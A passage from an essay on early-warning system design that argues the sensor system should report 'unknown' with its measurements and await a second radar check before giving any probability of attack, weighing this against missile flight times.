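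Reporting "unknown" avoids that confusion, particularly if the message includes the measurements, such as a bright source that has not moved in ten seconds and lies in line with the sun. Crews also need a procedure for responding to it. In June 1980 the checklists had no entry for distrusting the display, and an officer who gets an "unknown" with no instructions may treat it as an alarm or ignore it. The system will also label new types of missile "unknown". If the label appears too often, operators will stop looking, as they did on the DEW Line.

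Of these fallbacks, only calling for a second sensor adds information. In the example with the reflection included, the radar result changes the probability of attack from 4.8 per cent to either about 98 per cent or about 0.5 per cent. The drawback is the wait after a satellite alarm, which is 15 to 20 minutes for a missile launched from another continent. A second satellite could provide a result sooner, but it would be a weaker check.

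The system should probably report "unknown" with the measurements, request the second sensor automatically, and give no probability of attack until that sensor has had time to respond. Commanders would have to agree in advance how long to wait. For an intercontinental missile, they could wait for the radars and still have 10 to 15 minutes left. A missile from a nearby submarine might arrive before the second check was complete, and commanders would then have to act on "unknown" alone.
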